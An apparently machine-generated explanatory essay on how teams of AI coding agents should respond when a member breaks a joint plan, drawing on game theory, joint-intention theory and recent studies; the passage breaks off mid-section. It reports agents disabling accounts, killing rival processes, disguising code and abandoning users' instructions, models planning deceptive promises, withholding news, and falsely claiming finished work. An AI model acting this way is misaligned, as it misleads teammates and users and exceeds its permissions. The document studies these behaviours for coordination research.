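# How teams of AI agents should handle a member breaking a joint plan

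## Joint plans between AI agents and the game they repeat

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as writing text. In a coding agent, as *AECP* (2026) describes it, the model selects an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and the surrounding software, called the harness, executes it and returns the result. The model uses that result to choose the next action, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes or gives up.

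Agents that share a job need a joint plan, an agreed division of actions that each agent relies on when choosing its own. Agents sometimes depart from the plan by mistake, for gain, or because the plan was bad, and the others have to respond. The long-standing research on how they should respond is mostly about people and simple games, and research on language models is very new.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of its coding agent, describes how a team works in practice. One agent, the lead, starts the others and splits the job into tasks on a shared list. Agents cannot start a task that depends on another until the earlier one is complete. Members write to each other through mailboxes, which are files on disk. Each has its own context window (the text that the model has in front of it at a given moment), and the lead's earlier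 conversation does not carry over. So a member can get information about the plan only from its starting instructions, the project's files, the list and its mailbox. Anthropic warns users that two members editing the same file overwrite each other's work, and that a member that fails to mark a task complete holds up every task that depends on it.

### Why a plan is worth more than its steps

Two pieces of code can each be correct and still fail together. *The Specification Gap* (2026) gives a small example in which two agents write different parts of the same program component. For the data that both parts use, one agent leans towards lists and the other towards dictionaries. Either would work, as long as both agents chose the same one.

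*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on pairs of programming tasks that touch the same code. In the harder family, the two tasks call for clashing edits, though a solution that satisfies both exists. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62% of these pairs when given both tasks. Two agents working at the same time, each with one task and no knowledge of the other, solved 16%. Bad programming explains only part of the drop. In 58% of the cases where agents working in parallel failed on clashing tasks, each half passed its own tests, but no way of merging the halves passed the joint tests.

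Those agents had no plan, and a message channel did little to give them one. Joint success with a channel reached 32% at best, and about a third of the messages went unread. Success rose to 56% when the researchers also gave each agent the other's task word for word and told the two to solve both together. In 85% of their conversations about clashing tasks, these agents named an owner for the contested code. Runs with a named owner passed 61% of the time, against 29% for the rest. Some of that difference may arise because easy pairs of tasks are also easier to divide up. Still, the results are what we would expect if the agents had been failing because neither knew what the other would do.

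Relying on a joint plan is risky because an agent that counts on another to do a step stops guarding against the step being missed. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test of paired coding agents, gives an example. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines of a file and later reported that it had done so. Its partner relied on that report and could not verify it, because it was working on a separate copy of the code. After the merge, the check was missing. The promise was a commitment, meaning a stated action that one agent owes another under the plan, sometimes only once a condition holds.

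### Larger groups

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) covers groups of up to 80 agents. The agents did best where they depended least on each other.

In one experiment 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine and all with the same instructions, looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while separate agents that each searched one assigned stretch of code found 21. These totals overstate the group's advantage, because it used 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) against 6.5 million, and about half of its finds lay outside the core directories where the separate agents had to look. Inside those directories the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group's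 members specialised and built themselves tools, but none of them needed another's work to be right, and an agent that missed a flaw did not disrupt the others' searches.

Software construction is different because each part depends on others. Anthropic had groups of agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, and tracked how many of their proposed changes were merged into the shared version and how much they worked on each other's files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 had agents that shared files and still merged their changes. The games were bad in every case. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference.

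In a third experiment, the agents had no common goal. The researchers started three copies of one model and told each to rewrite the same running program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Within four hours, the agents had mistaken each other's edits for deliberate obstruction and begun disabling accounts, running scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguising their own code as another agent's. Over 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98%, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave way, abandoning their own users' instructions. The agents had no joint plan to break, but they mistook the effects of conflicting instructions for hostility, and a team could misread a real deviation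 in the same way.

According to Anthropic, agents work well together when one can treat another as a tool with a defined input and output, but struggle when they have to treat each other as "distinct, long-lived peers". People who deal with each other for years can rely on reputations, courts and colleagues' memories, which agents mostly lack.

### Three agents and a database

Suppose three coding agents, A, B and C, work on a shop's software. A is migrating the customer records, which means copying them in batches from an old database to a new one. B is building the billing pages and C the sales reports, and both read the new database while A fills it. All three agree not to change the database's format (its columns and what each holds) until A reports the migration complete. Halfway through, B splits the address column into street and city.

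The case is invented but ordinary. *Relic* (2026) opens with a nearly identical one, in which one agent changes a shared interface while another updates a program that uses the old one. Hall (2026) points out in *AI agent collisions* that human developers caused each other the same problem before coding agents existed, when one developer's migration went in while another's code still assumed the previous format.

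B's change is a deviation, since the term covers any departure from the plan, whatever its cause or merit. Other terms may also apply, depending on how the change came about.

- **By accident.** B runs a routine tool that rewrites the format as a side effect, and B had no means of knowing that it would.
- **For its own score.** B's instructions reward it for passing the billing tests, which pass sooner with two columns. The cost falls on A and C.
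- **For the team's good.** B notices that the single column cuts off long addresses, so that every batch loses data. A is not reading its messages, and B changes the format to stop the loss.

Any of these can end well or badly. If A is between batches, its copying script may pick up the new format and the migration may finish early, with better data. If A is in the middle of a batch, the script crashes, leaving half the records in the old format and half in the new, and C's reports omit customers without any warning. B's motive does not determine which of these happens, because a selfish or a conscientious change can come at either time.

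A breach is a deviation that the member could have avoided and that nobody with the authority to permit it had permitted. The selfish change is a breach, and so is the well-meant one, however good B's reasons, but the accident is not. Only the selfish change is also a defection, which is a breach that benefits the member and leaves the others worse off.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

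The prisoner's dilemma is game theory's standard model of the selfish case. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. The table shows one player's points, labeled with the usual letters: T for temptation, R for reward, P for punishment and S for the sucker's payoff.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
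| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Suppose B and C could each pass their own tests sooner by changing the database to a format of their own. If both leave it alone, they get 3 each. If only B changes it, B gets 5 and C gets 0. If both change it, neither's code works properly and they get 1 each. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* uses the same figures, in euros, to show that a player gets more by defecting (here, changing the database) whatever the other does. Defecting gets it 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both players can see this, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

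The exact numbers matter less than their order. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* states the general conditions as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition, here 6 > 5, means that two players earn more by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

In a repeated game, the same players face this choice round after round and can react to what happened before. If δ (delta) is the chance, after any round, that another one follows, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, a laboratory experiment with people, used δ = 7/8, which gives an average of eight rounds, and δ = 1/8, which gives about 1.14. Economists also call δ the discount factor, meaning the weight of the next round's points relative to this round's. Under either meaning, three points in every round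 are worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ) in total, or 24 at δ = 7/8 and about 3.4 at δ = 1/8.

A strategy is a rule for choosing each move based on the earlier ones. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. The two strategies respond differently to a single defection. Suppose B defects only in the third round. Against tit-for-tat, B collects 3, 3, 5, 0, 3 and so on. Compared with steady cooperation, it gains two points in the third round and loses three in the fourth, after which cooperation resumes. Against grim trigger, B also gets 5 in the third round, but it can never earn more than 1 in any later round, even if it cooperates again. Whether the threat of these lower payoffs deters B from defecting depends on δ.

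Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments whose results the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in the early 1980s. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the first tournament and found that the result depended on its design, the criterion of success and the payoffs. Tit-for-tat is therefore a clear example of reciprocity but a doubtful general policy. Neither tit-for-tat nor grim trigger allows for noise, meaning errors that change an intended action into a different one or make it look like one.

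### Where the game fits a team

According to IEEE's *Multiagent systems*, the agents in a system can have fully cooperative, fully competitive or mixed interests. The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed case. It fits a team whose members have separate scores or answer to separate users, and where one member can do better by letting another down. When Anthropic had language-model agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, all of them settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choice, so a team of them may all defect at once, unlike the textbook case in which one agent defects against another.

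The game fits poorly when the members share a goal. Suppose B and C each count the other's points as much as their own. Each then wants the highest total, which is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. Cooperating is now better whatever the other does (6 against 5, or 5 against 2), so neither is tempted to defect and a threat of punishment would have nothing to deter.

Such a team can still fail through ignorance and error. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by 2025 models by hand. They attributed 42% of the failures to an agent acting as if its partner's announced work did not exist, 32% to an agent not doing what it had promised, and 26% to poor communication. Even the broken promises don't look much like defection, because both agents failed the task if their changes would not merge. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents running the newer Opus 4.8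 often tried to keep their commitments and failed anyway. Some agreed on a correct design, but then each left the merging to the other.

The table also has no cell for a well-meant change. A move that leaves everyone better off doesn't count as defection in the game, even if the plan forbids it. But A and C can't see B's payoffs or reasons. They see only that the database has a different format, so they can't tell whether the change was selfish or well-meant.

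Within one working session, the game repeats. Anthropic recommends five or six tasks per member, and at every handover a member can keep or break the agreement. The team lasts only for that session, and resuming the session does not bring back members that ran inside the lead's process. Even mid-project, as *Relic* notes, an agent that replaces B is not automatically bound by what B agreed. A shared task list can also show everyone when the last round is coming. In a true prisoner's dilemma, this undermines cooperation from the start, because defection pays in the last round, so nobody has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

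Memory can raise δ again. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a process that reviews an agent's past sessions and curates what it remembers. The process is meant to improve the agent's work, and recording which teammates kept their word would be a different use. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* followed the AI Village, a long-running project whose agents have a shared goal, memory files and a group chat. The people who build a team therefore decide, to a fair extent, how large δ is.

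### Release, sanction, forgiveness and ratification

A and C can deal with B's change in four ways, which are easy to confuse. Release is permission to depart from a commitment, given before the act by someone entitled to give it, as when B asks first and is allowed to split the column. A sanction is a penalty the team imposes on B for a breach, such as taking away its right to edit the database. Forgiveness means that A and C resume cooperating without imposing the full sanction, though they still count what B did as a breach. Ratification is approval after the act, which makes the change count as if it had been permitted, so B has no breach to answer for.

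## Mistakes, broken promises and justified changes of plan

A and C can't choose among these responses until they know what kind of deviation B made. Sanctioning B for an accident would punish it for something it couldn't help, and B needs no forgiveness for a change that the plan allowed. There are four kinds of deviation, each with its own test.

| Kind | Test | In the database team |
|---|---|---|
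| **Mistake** | The member was trying to follow the plan and had no means of knowing that its action departed from it. | B runs a routine tool that splits the address column, a side effect B could not have known about. |
| **Inability** | Nothing open to the member, with its tools and in the time it had, would have met the commitment. | A owes the others a report when the last batch is in, but the machine it runs on shuts down first. |
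| **Justified revision** | The goal is complete, impossible or pointless, and the member makes the others aware of this. | B finds that the single column cuts off long addresses. It stops building for that format, tells A and C why, and changes nothing in the database. |
| **Breach** | The member could have kept to the plan, and nobody entitled to do so had permitted the departure. | B splits the column to pass its own tests sooner, or splits it unasked to save the addresses. |

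A careless mistake can be a breach. If the tool's manual mentions the side effect and B didn't read it, B could have avoided the change, so the change is a breach even though B meant no harm. Calling it a breach is less harsh than it seems, because it means only that B has something to answer for, and the others can still take B's motive into account when they respond. Inability excuses only the failure to act. If A knew when it promised the report that the machine would shut down first, A could have avoided making the promise, so its inability to deliver the report doesn't excuse the promise.

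A revision is justified only if B has a good reason for it and tells the others. It isn't obvious why telling them should determine whether B has broken the plan.

### When a member may drop a shared goal

The standard answer comes from joint-intention theory, which Levesque, Cohen and Nunes worked out in *On Acting Together* (1990). Their example is a convoy of two cars, in which one driver leads the other home until the follower knows the way. Suppose each driver only intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. A leader who realises they don't know where the follower lives has no reason to go on and can speed away. A follower who recognises the road can pull over to enjoy the scenery. Even if both drivers are considerate, the leader may see the follower stop with engine trouble, conclude that the follower now knows the way, and drive on. A follower who foresees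 this may be afraid to stop.

Levesque and colleagues build their remedy from the case of a single agent. An agent is committed to a goal if it believes the goal is not yet true, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting it until it believes one of three things:

- the goal is now true;
- the goal can never be true;
- the reason for wanting it no longer holds.

This definition can't be extended to two agents just by replacing belief with mutual belief, meaning that each believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. The pair would then have to share a goal until they mutually believed that one of the three conditions held. But if B alone discovers that the goal is impossible, B can't go on wanting it, so the shared goal lapses while A still doesn't know, before the mutual belief that the definition requires. Letting the commitment end whenever the two stop mutually believing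 in the goal would be worse, since any doubt about the other member would then dissolve the agreement.

Levesque and colleagues solve this by requiring less of each member, which only has to keep a weak goal. A member has a weak goal if it still wants the goal in the ordinary way, if it believes the goal is already true and wants both members to mutually believe so, or if it believes the goal can never be true and wants mutual belief about that. Two members are jointly committed when they mutually believe that the goal is not yet true and that both want it in the ordinary way. After that, they only have to keep mutually believing that each has it as a weak goal, until they mutually believe that the goal is true, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer holds.

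The duty to notify follows from this definition. When a member privately learns that the goal is complete or impossible, it stops wanting the goal and the joint commitment ends. The weak goal survives in one of its other two forms, because the definition requires it to last until there is mutual belief. The member therefore no longer has to pursue the goal but must tell the others what it has learned. In the convoy, a follower who knows the way must signal, and a leader who sees no signal can assume that the follower still needs to be led.

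Levesque and colleagues prove this only for the first two grounds. Their definition of a weak goal doesn't cover a member who alone learns that the reason for the goal has gone. Read literally, the definition requires that member to keep working on the goal until the others know too, so telling them is still how the member can stop.

Now suppose the goal of A, B and C is for every record to reach the new database intact and in the agreed format. Once B sees that the format cuts off addresses, it knows that the goal is impossible. B may then drop the goal, but it must explain why to A and C. The theory does not entitle B to substitute a different goal. A two-column format is a new plan, so B needs permission from whoever can give it. B's well-meant change was therefore only partly justified, because B had grounds to stop but not to change the format alone.

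B might reply that A was not reading its messages. The theory is weakest in this case, because Levesque and colleagues assume that members can always reach mutual belief eventually and set aside cases where communication is impossible. They do allow the agreed reason for a commitment to include an expiry date, so a team could agree in advance that silence for a set time ends the commitment. Even without such a term, B could have written to C and left A a message.

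An announcement without evidence may not create mutual belief either. Levesque and colleagues point out that a party to a contract must be ready to show the other that the work is done, which is why contracts normally name something concrete to deliver. B's message would be more convincing if it included a truncated address.

### Building the duty into software

In the 1990s the computer scientist Milind Tambe implemented the theory in a program called STEAM, which he tested on teams of simulated helicopter pilots. Earlier versions of the pilots had relied on coordination rules that programmers wrote case by case. On one mission, a scout flew ahead and crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.

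STEAM gave every pilot the same general rules of teamwork. It specified the conditions that would make each team activity achieved, unachievable or irrelevant, which covers the third ground as well. If a pilot privately came to believe that one of these conditions had been met, it had to tell the team so that everyone stopped together.

Tambe changed the theory in two practical ways. First, STEAM sent a message only when the chance that the others didn't already know its contents, multiplied by the damage from poor coordination, was greater than the burden of sending it. If the chance is 10% and the damage is 50, the expected damage is 5, so a message with a burden of 2 is worth sending. The second change dealt with members who can't report, such as the crashed scout. STEAM recorded how each team activity depended on its members' roles, so the survivors could work out that losing the scout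 had made the activity unachievable and give the role to someone else.

STEAM's pilots notified each other because the program required it. An agent built on a language model has no such rule unless its developers add one, but it can easily write a promise without it.

### Coding agents that don't do what they announced

Khatua and colleagues built CooperBench, a set of 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents each add one feature, working on separate copies of the code. They can message each other, and a message appears in the recipient's prompt at its next step. When both have finished, the test software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, two agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent adding both features.

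Announcing a plan helped the agents avoid conflicting edits, which occurred in 29.4% of runs when an agent stated a plan in its first turn and 51.5% otherwise. But having a message channel made no significant difference to how many tasks succeeded. Agents agreed on who would edit which lines and then wrote code that didn't work together, or never wrote the code they had announced.

Khatua and colleagues attribute 32% of the failures reviewed to broken promises, but this category also includes agents that never made an agreement the other could check, so the figure is not a rate of breach. The category would also cover different kinds of deviation that have the same result, whether an agent lost track of an edit, used up its limit of 100 actions or decided the edit wasn't worth making.

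The researchers could at least read both agents' logs, but until the merge, each agent has only its partner's word. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training makes this worse, since models learn to distrust claims they can't verify, and here they must rely on them. They suggest that agents paste the changed lines, or the exact form of a shared function, into their messages. This would let a partner catch a missing edit early, though the partner still wouldn't know why it was missing.

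### A definition of a broken commitment

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) offers a stricter definition. In its game, two agents share a stock of resources such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that need particular combinations of them. Each agent can send up to five messages, and then both buy at the same time. If together they try to buy more of any resource than there is, neither earns a reward in that round. Each game has four rounds, and the main experiment covered 720 games between three models.

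Under this definition, an agent breaks a commitment if it publicly states what it will do, specifically enough for the other party to rely on, and then does something materially different without first publicly revising or withdrawing the statement. For example, an agent might promise to take four units of silicon and no fibre, then buy four of silicon and six of fibre. The clause about public revision resembles the duty to notify, but it is more lenient because it requires only notice, while joint-intention theory also requires one of three grounds.

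A language model labelled the rounds, and its labels agreed moderately well with those of human readers on a sample of 40. It found broken commitments in 17.1% of all rounds. The share was 7.4% in rounds where the pair reached the best joint result and 41.7% in rounds where they tried to buy more than the supply.

The agents' private reasoning shows two ways they came to depart from a split they had proposed. In some cases, an agent proposed a split and then worked out its purchase from scratch, without referring to its own proposal. This is closer to carelessness than to a mistake, because the agent could have consulted the proposal in the conversation. In other cases, the partner accepted the plan and the proposer abandoned it when it noticed a larger reward for itself, which is a defection.

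The partner can't tell such lapses from rational defection because it sees only what the other agent bought, not its private reasoning. Even with that reasoning available, Yao and colleagues leave distinguishing the two to future work.

A further experiment with one pairing of models ruled out one innocent explanation, that the agents broke commitments because they knew too little about each other's needs. When both agents could see the full list of each other's projects, the share of rounds in which they held incompatible beliefs about the situation fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, but broken commitments fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%.

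### Promises broken when breaking them pays

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six games with complete rules, each played once. The prompt contained the rules, a promise the model had supposedly made in public, the other players' promises, and the model's goal, which was to maximise its own payout. When the models then chose an action, they broke their promise in 56.6% of scenarios on average, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

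Some of these broken promises hurt nobody. In the fishing game, three players may each catch up to five fish, and the lake collapses if the total exceeds nine. If all three have promised to catch two, one of them can take five without causing a collapse. In the public-goods game, however, breaking a promise to contribute hurts the other players. Each player has five tokens, and the group equally divides one and a half times the total contributed. If all three contribute everything, they get 7.5 each. If one keeps its tokens, it gets 10 and the others get 5 each.

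Shi and colleagues worked out in advance every case where a model could gain by breaking its promise. The models broke their promises in 72.9% of the cases where doing so left the group no worse off, and in 38.4% of the cases where it harmed the group.

All of these are breaches by the four tests, including the harmless ones. The model had the promise in its prompt, could have kept it, and had no permission to break it. But the researchers wrote the promise and told the model to maximise its payout, so the result may not apply to promises that an agent makes itself.

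A judge model also rated the models' written reasoning in 20,428 cases of broken promises, on a scale from no mention of the promise to open strategic calculation. For most models, the reasoning in a majority of cases either ignored the promise or mentioned it without acknowledging that the model was breaking it (the two lowest grades). GPT-5-mini did not mention the promise in 83.3% of cases, compared with 18.6% for Qwen3-235B.

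### When the plan already contains the lie

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues let agents make their own promises over ten rounds. In each round, an agent writes a private plan stating what it intends to do and what it plans to announce, then announces an action to the group, then acts. A broken promise counts as premeditated if the agent announced a different action from the one in its private plan and then did not do what it announced. Shi's master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception* (2026), gives fuller results for the same design, with groups of five agents and three models.

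In one of the games, five diners split a bill equally, and a deceptive plan is to announce the cheap dish and then order the expensive one. The cheap dish is worth 5 to the diner and costs 2, while the expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. Each diner comes out 3 ahead if all order the cheap dish and 2 ahead if all order the expensive one. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 5 in enjoyment and pays only 1.2 more, a fifth of the extra 6.

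GPT-5.2 broke its promise 96.7% of the time in this game, and 99.9% of those breaches were already in its private plan. Breach rates varied widely between games. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in a game where the group's earnings depend on its least hard-working member, but broke 61.9% of its promises in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone suffers a larger loss unless one player bears a cost. Shi's figures imply that, across all models and games, agents had planned about four-fifths of their broken promises. The summary of *When Agents Lie* gives the planned share as above 96% for both GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick in two games, but the thesis reports only 32.3% for GPT-5.2 in one of them.

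In the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken promises were premeditated. Shi thinks the agent meant to volunteer but backed out after seeing that others had offered. As in the convoy problem, the agent privately decides that the goal is taken care of and drops out without telling anyone, and if every volunteer does the same, nobody is left.

Most broken promises in the repeated study were planned, while most models in the one-shot study broke promises without acknowledging it. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. The judge in the one-shot study looked for an acknowledgement in words. The repeated study compared three recorded choices, so an agent that planned to announce a cheap dish and order an expensive one counted as premeditating, even if it never described this as breaking a promise.

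The two designs also lead models to write different things. A model that has to write down both what it will announce and what it will do can hardly avoid comparing them, whereas one that receives a ready-made promise and briefly explains its action can ignore the promise. Shi thinks this explains the difference, since agents given a planning stage also use it to plan deception. That is plausible, but the number of rounds, the origin of the promise and the set of models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the planning stage. Both studies also rely on text that the models wrote, which may not reflect how they decided.

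A further experiment in the thesis removed the announcement stage. Four agents running GPT-5.4 had to keep a settlement supplied and could send any messages they liked. Agents with competing goals planned some deception in 24.65% of their turns, compared with 4.75% for agents who all wanted the settlement to survive. In 61% to 93% of the turns with planned deception, depending on the mix of goals, the agent withheld what it knew and sent no false message. A teammate who checks messages for lies would miss this, even though a member who withholds news that the goal is out of reach violates the duty to notify.

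In these experiments, a teammate could tell that a promise had been broken by comparing the announcement with the action, but it could not see the other agent's private plan. Its impression of the other agent was a poor guide to that plan. When one Llama 4 Maverick agent shared a table with four Claude Opus 4.6 agents in the dining game, it earned 0.02 per round and they earned 2.62. Yet its trust in them, on a five-point scale, rose from 2.08 in the early rounds to 3.27 in the late ones. Shi explains that the Claude agents' announcements had become more consistent, and the Llama agent mistook this consistency for goodwill.

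### Promises that an agent has no means of keeping

A promise broken through inability is the easiest kind to recognise from outside, sometimes before anything has gone wrong. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises such as a chatbot's offer to remind the user tomorrow when it runs only in reply to a message. They call a promise of later action empty if nothing in the agent's tools or running conditions would let the agent keep it. The agent may lack the tool, not be running at the time, or have promised something on behalf of a third party it can't direct.

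The researchers gave models 293 requests for things such as reminders, monitoring and callbacks. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of responses. Most of these failures were empty promises, and the rest were false claims that the job was already done. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4% of responses. Its rate was lower mostly because it declined requests and explained how users could get what they wanted themselves. The automatic checker flags too many responses as failures, but even if every flag that human readers disputed was wrong, the small models' failure rate would still be at least 31.5%.

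Telling the small models when they would run and what they couldn't do cut their failures to 25.0%, which suggests that many of the empty promises came from not knowing their own circumstances. When the models had a scheduler, the same information didn't change the failure rate. Excluding replies that were waiting for details from the user, they promised without calling the scheduler in 7.6% of the cases where the promise needed a call. The agent had the means to act in these cases. The missing call proves that it hadn't arranged to keep its promise, but not whether it forgot or never meant to act.

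These promises were made to users, but the check should also work between agents. Tang and colleagues' check needs only the agent's reply, its tool calls and a description of its set-up, and whoever assembles a team has that description. If A promises to report when the last batch is in, C can check whether A will be running then, and arrange a different signal if A won't be.

A and C can investigate B's change in much the same way. They can check the permissions and logs to see whether B could have left the column alone, and the mailbox to see whether B wrote to them before the change or only afterwards. If B gives cut-off addresses as its reason, they can put a long address into the old format and see whether it gets cut off. None of this reveals what B was trying to do. If B sent no warning and the logs don't show how the change came about, a selfish change and an honest accident may look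 alike, and A and C will have to respond without knowing which it was.

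## Who can release a member from a commitment

Suppose the mailbox shows that B asked both teammates for permission before splitting the address column. A agreed, but C refused because its sales reports read the single column. B split the column anyway. Whether that was a breach depends on whether A alone had the power to release B from the commitment.

### Debtor, creditor and context

*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) describes a commitment as a relation between three parties and a condition, written C(x, y, G, p). The debtor x owes it to the creditor y to bring about the condition p. The context G is the group whose rules govern the commitment and which settles disputes about it. In B's promise to A, B is the debtor, A is the creditor, the team is the context, and the condition is that the format stays the same until A reports the migration complete. Singh's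 later essay *Commitments in multiagent systems* gives the example of an eBay seller, who owes the goods to the buyer. eBay is the context and may penalise a seller who doesn't ship.

The debtor discharges a commitment by bringing its condition about. The debtor may also cancel it, but only as far as the group's policies allow, because A could not rely on a promise that B could drop at will. The creditor or the context can also release the debtor, which counts as neither success nor failure. In Singh's account, release removes the whole commitment, so if A lets B split one column and nothing else, A has in effect released B from the old promise and accepted a narrower one.

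A's "go ahead" releases B from a commitment only if the team's rules give A the power to release B. Singh borrows this idea from the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who called the ability to change someone else's legal position a power. In Singh's version, an agent has such a power if the group is committed to making the change when that agent asks for it.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, call this entitlement standing and define who has it. For a commitment c,

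St(c) = {the creditor} ∪ {anyone the creditor named to decide on c} ∪ {anyone the governing policy lets release c}.

An agent's standing to release another member depends on the commitment, so A may be able to release B from one promise but not from another. Rank alone doesn't give an agent standing, so the lead agent that started B and assigned its tasks can release B from its promise to A only if A or the team's policy grants it that standing.

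### When two members agree and one refuses

The definition doesn't settle B's case until we say who the creditor was, because the agreement had three parties. On one reading, B made two promises, one to A and one to C. The philosopher David Owens, whom Wei and colleagues cite, says the power to release belongs to the promisee, the person who received the promise. On this reading, A could release B only from the promise to A. B still owed C an unchanged format, so the split breached only the promise to C.

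The other reading is that each member made its promise to the team. Singh calls this a collective commitment, and the members may give it up only when they mutually believe that the goal is impossible. The team is then both creditor and context, so only the team can release a member, through whatever procedure it uses to make decisions.

The two readings give different results in practice. *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (Cignarale and Rincon Galeana, 2026) uses the example of a party for three friends. If each pair talks separately and everyone says yes, each friend is committed to each of the others, but the three have no commitment as a group. The paper's logic also distinguishes a guest who declines from one who never replies, since the silent guest has committed to nothing either way. Likewise, if C had never answered B, its silence would not have been a release.

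Margaret Gilbert's theory gives C the strongest position. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert 2022), José and Marta are walking to the bank when José announces that he is going home. Marta may well feel that he should have got her agreement first. On Gilbert's account, this is because the two have a joint commitment, which people form by openly showing that they are ready to pursue a goal as one body. They made it together, so both must take part in ending it. José might still be right to leave, all things considered, but he would be failing to do what he owed Marta. In the database example, this means A and B can't drop the agreed format without C.

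Gilbert allows exceptions where the parties have a different understanding from the start. Two acquaintances who start walking together "as long as that suits them both" can part whenever they like. People can also agree in advance to let one member make commitments for all of them, and a team could agree on a way to end commitments too. If A, B and C had agreed that two votes were enough to end one, C would have consented to the procedure by which A and B outvoted it.

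Michael Bratman explains acting together without this obligation. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), he argues that two people share an intention when each intends that they do something together, partly through the other's intention and with compatible plans, and each will keep that intention only if the other does. An exchange of promises can make their intentions depend on each other in this way, but so can the fact that neither could do it alone. For example, the members of a string quartet could play well together even if they all insisted that they owed each other nothing.

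Bratman develops his theory for pairs and sets larger groups aside. Extended to three, it suggests that the shared intention ended when A and B stopped intending to keep the single column, whatever C wanted. Whether they wronged C is a separate question. In his reply to Gilbert, *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* (2022), Bratman argues that we can't infer obligations directly from a shared intention, or a shared intention directly from obligations, and that the obligations need the support of a further moral rule. Such a rule may well apply to B, because B gave its word and C relied on it when writing its reports. So Gilbert and Bratman could both conclude that B owed C something. They would disagree about agents that had merely fallen into a division of work and each still intended to keep it up. Bratman would want a reason for thinking that any of those agents owed anything.

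Gilbert says that her theory captures how ordinary people understand acting together. *Intuitions about Joint Commitment* (Michael and Butterfill, 2022) tested this with one of her own examples. Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill, and on the way Olive tells a friend, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill." Readers rated the accuracy of her statement at 4.56 out of 5 when nothing had changed and 2.43 when both hikers had secretly decided to turn back early. Ratings of whether the two had a commitment fell from 4.08 to 2.43. On Gilbert's theory, neither rating should have fallen, because a private change of mind doesn't end a joint intention or commitment.

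Michael and Butterfill also describe an earlier study by Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, in which people thought that someone leaving a joint activity should tell the others but didn't have to ask permission. The philosopher Guido Löhr objected that the study worded the two questions differently, asking whether people "should" notify the others but whether they "have to" ask permission. The evidence doesn't favour Gilbert's view of what people believe. This matters less for software, because builders can adopt her rule whether or not most people share it.

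In *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, Grosz and Hunsberger propose that computer agents may update their intentions about a group's activity only in accordance with a decision of the group. Under this rule, neither a single member nor a smaller subgroup can change the plan, so two members of a three-member group can't simply outvote the third. But a group can adopt majority voting if it specifies what each member may submit, when they may submit it, which combinations of submissions make a decision, and how every member learns the result.

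The choice of procedure is a practical matter. Requiring everyone's consent protects C's work but lets C hold the team to a format that cuts off addresses. Majority rule lets the team abandon the bad format, but then no member can fully rely on what the others have agreed. A sensible middle course would let two members change the format if A is one of them and C has time to adapt its reports first. A's consent would be required because its copying script is the work most likely to break.

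### How language models respond when someone cancels

Wei and colleagues tested whether models take standing into account at all, using a simulated company chat in which one assistant serves a whole team. In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and it promises to. A later message cancels the request, and then a bot announces that the agenda is final.

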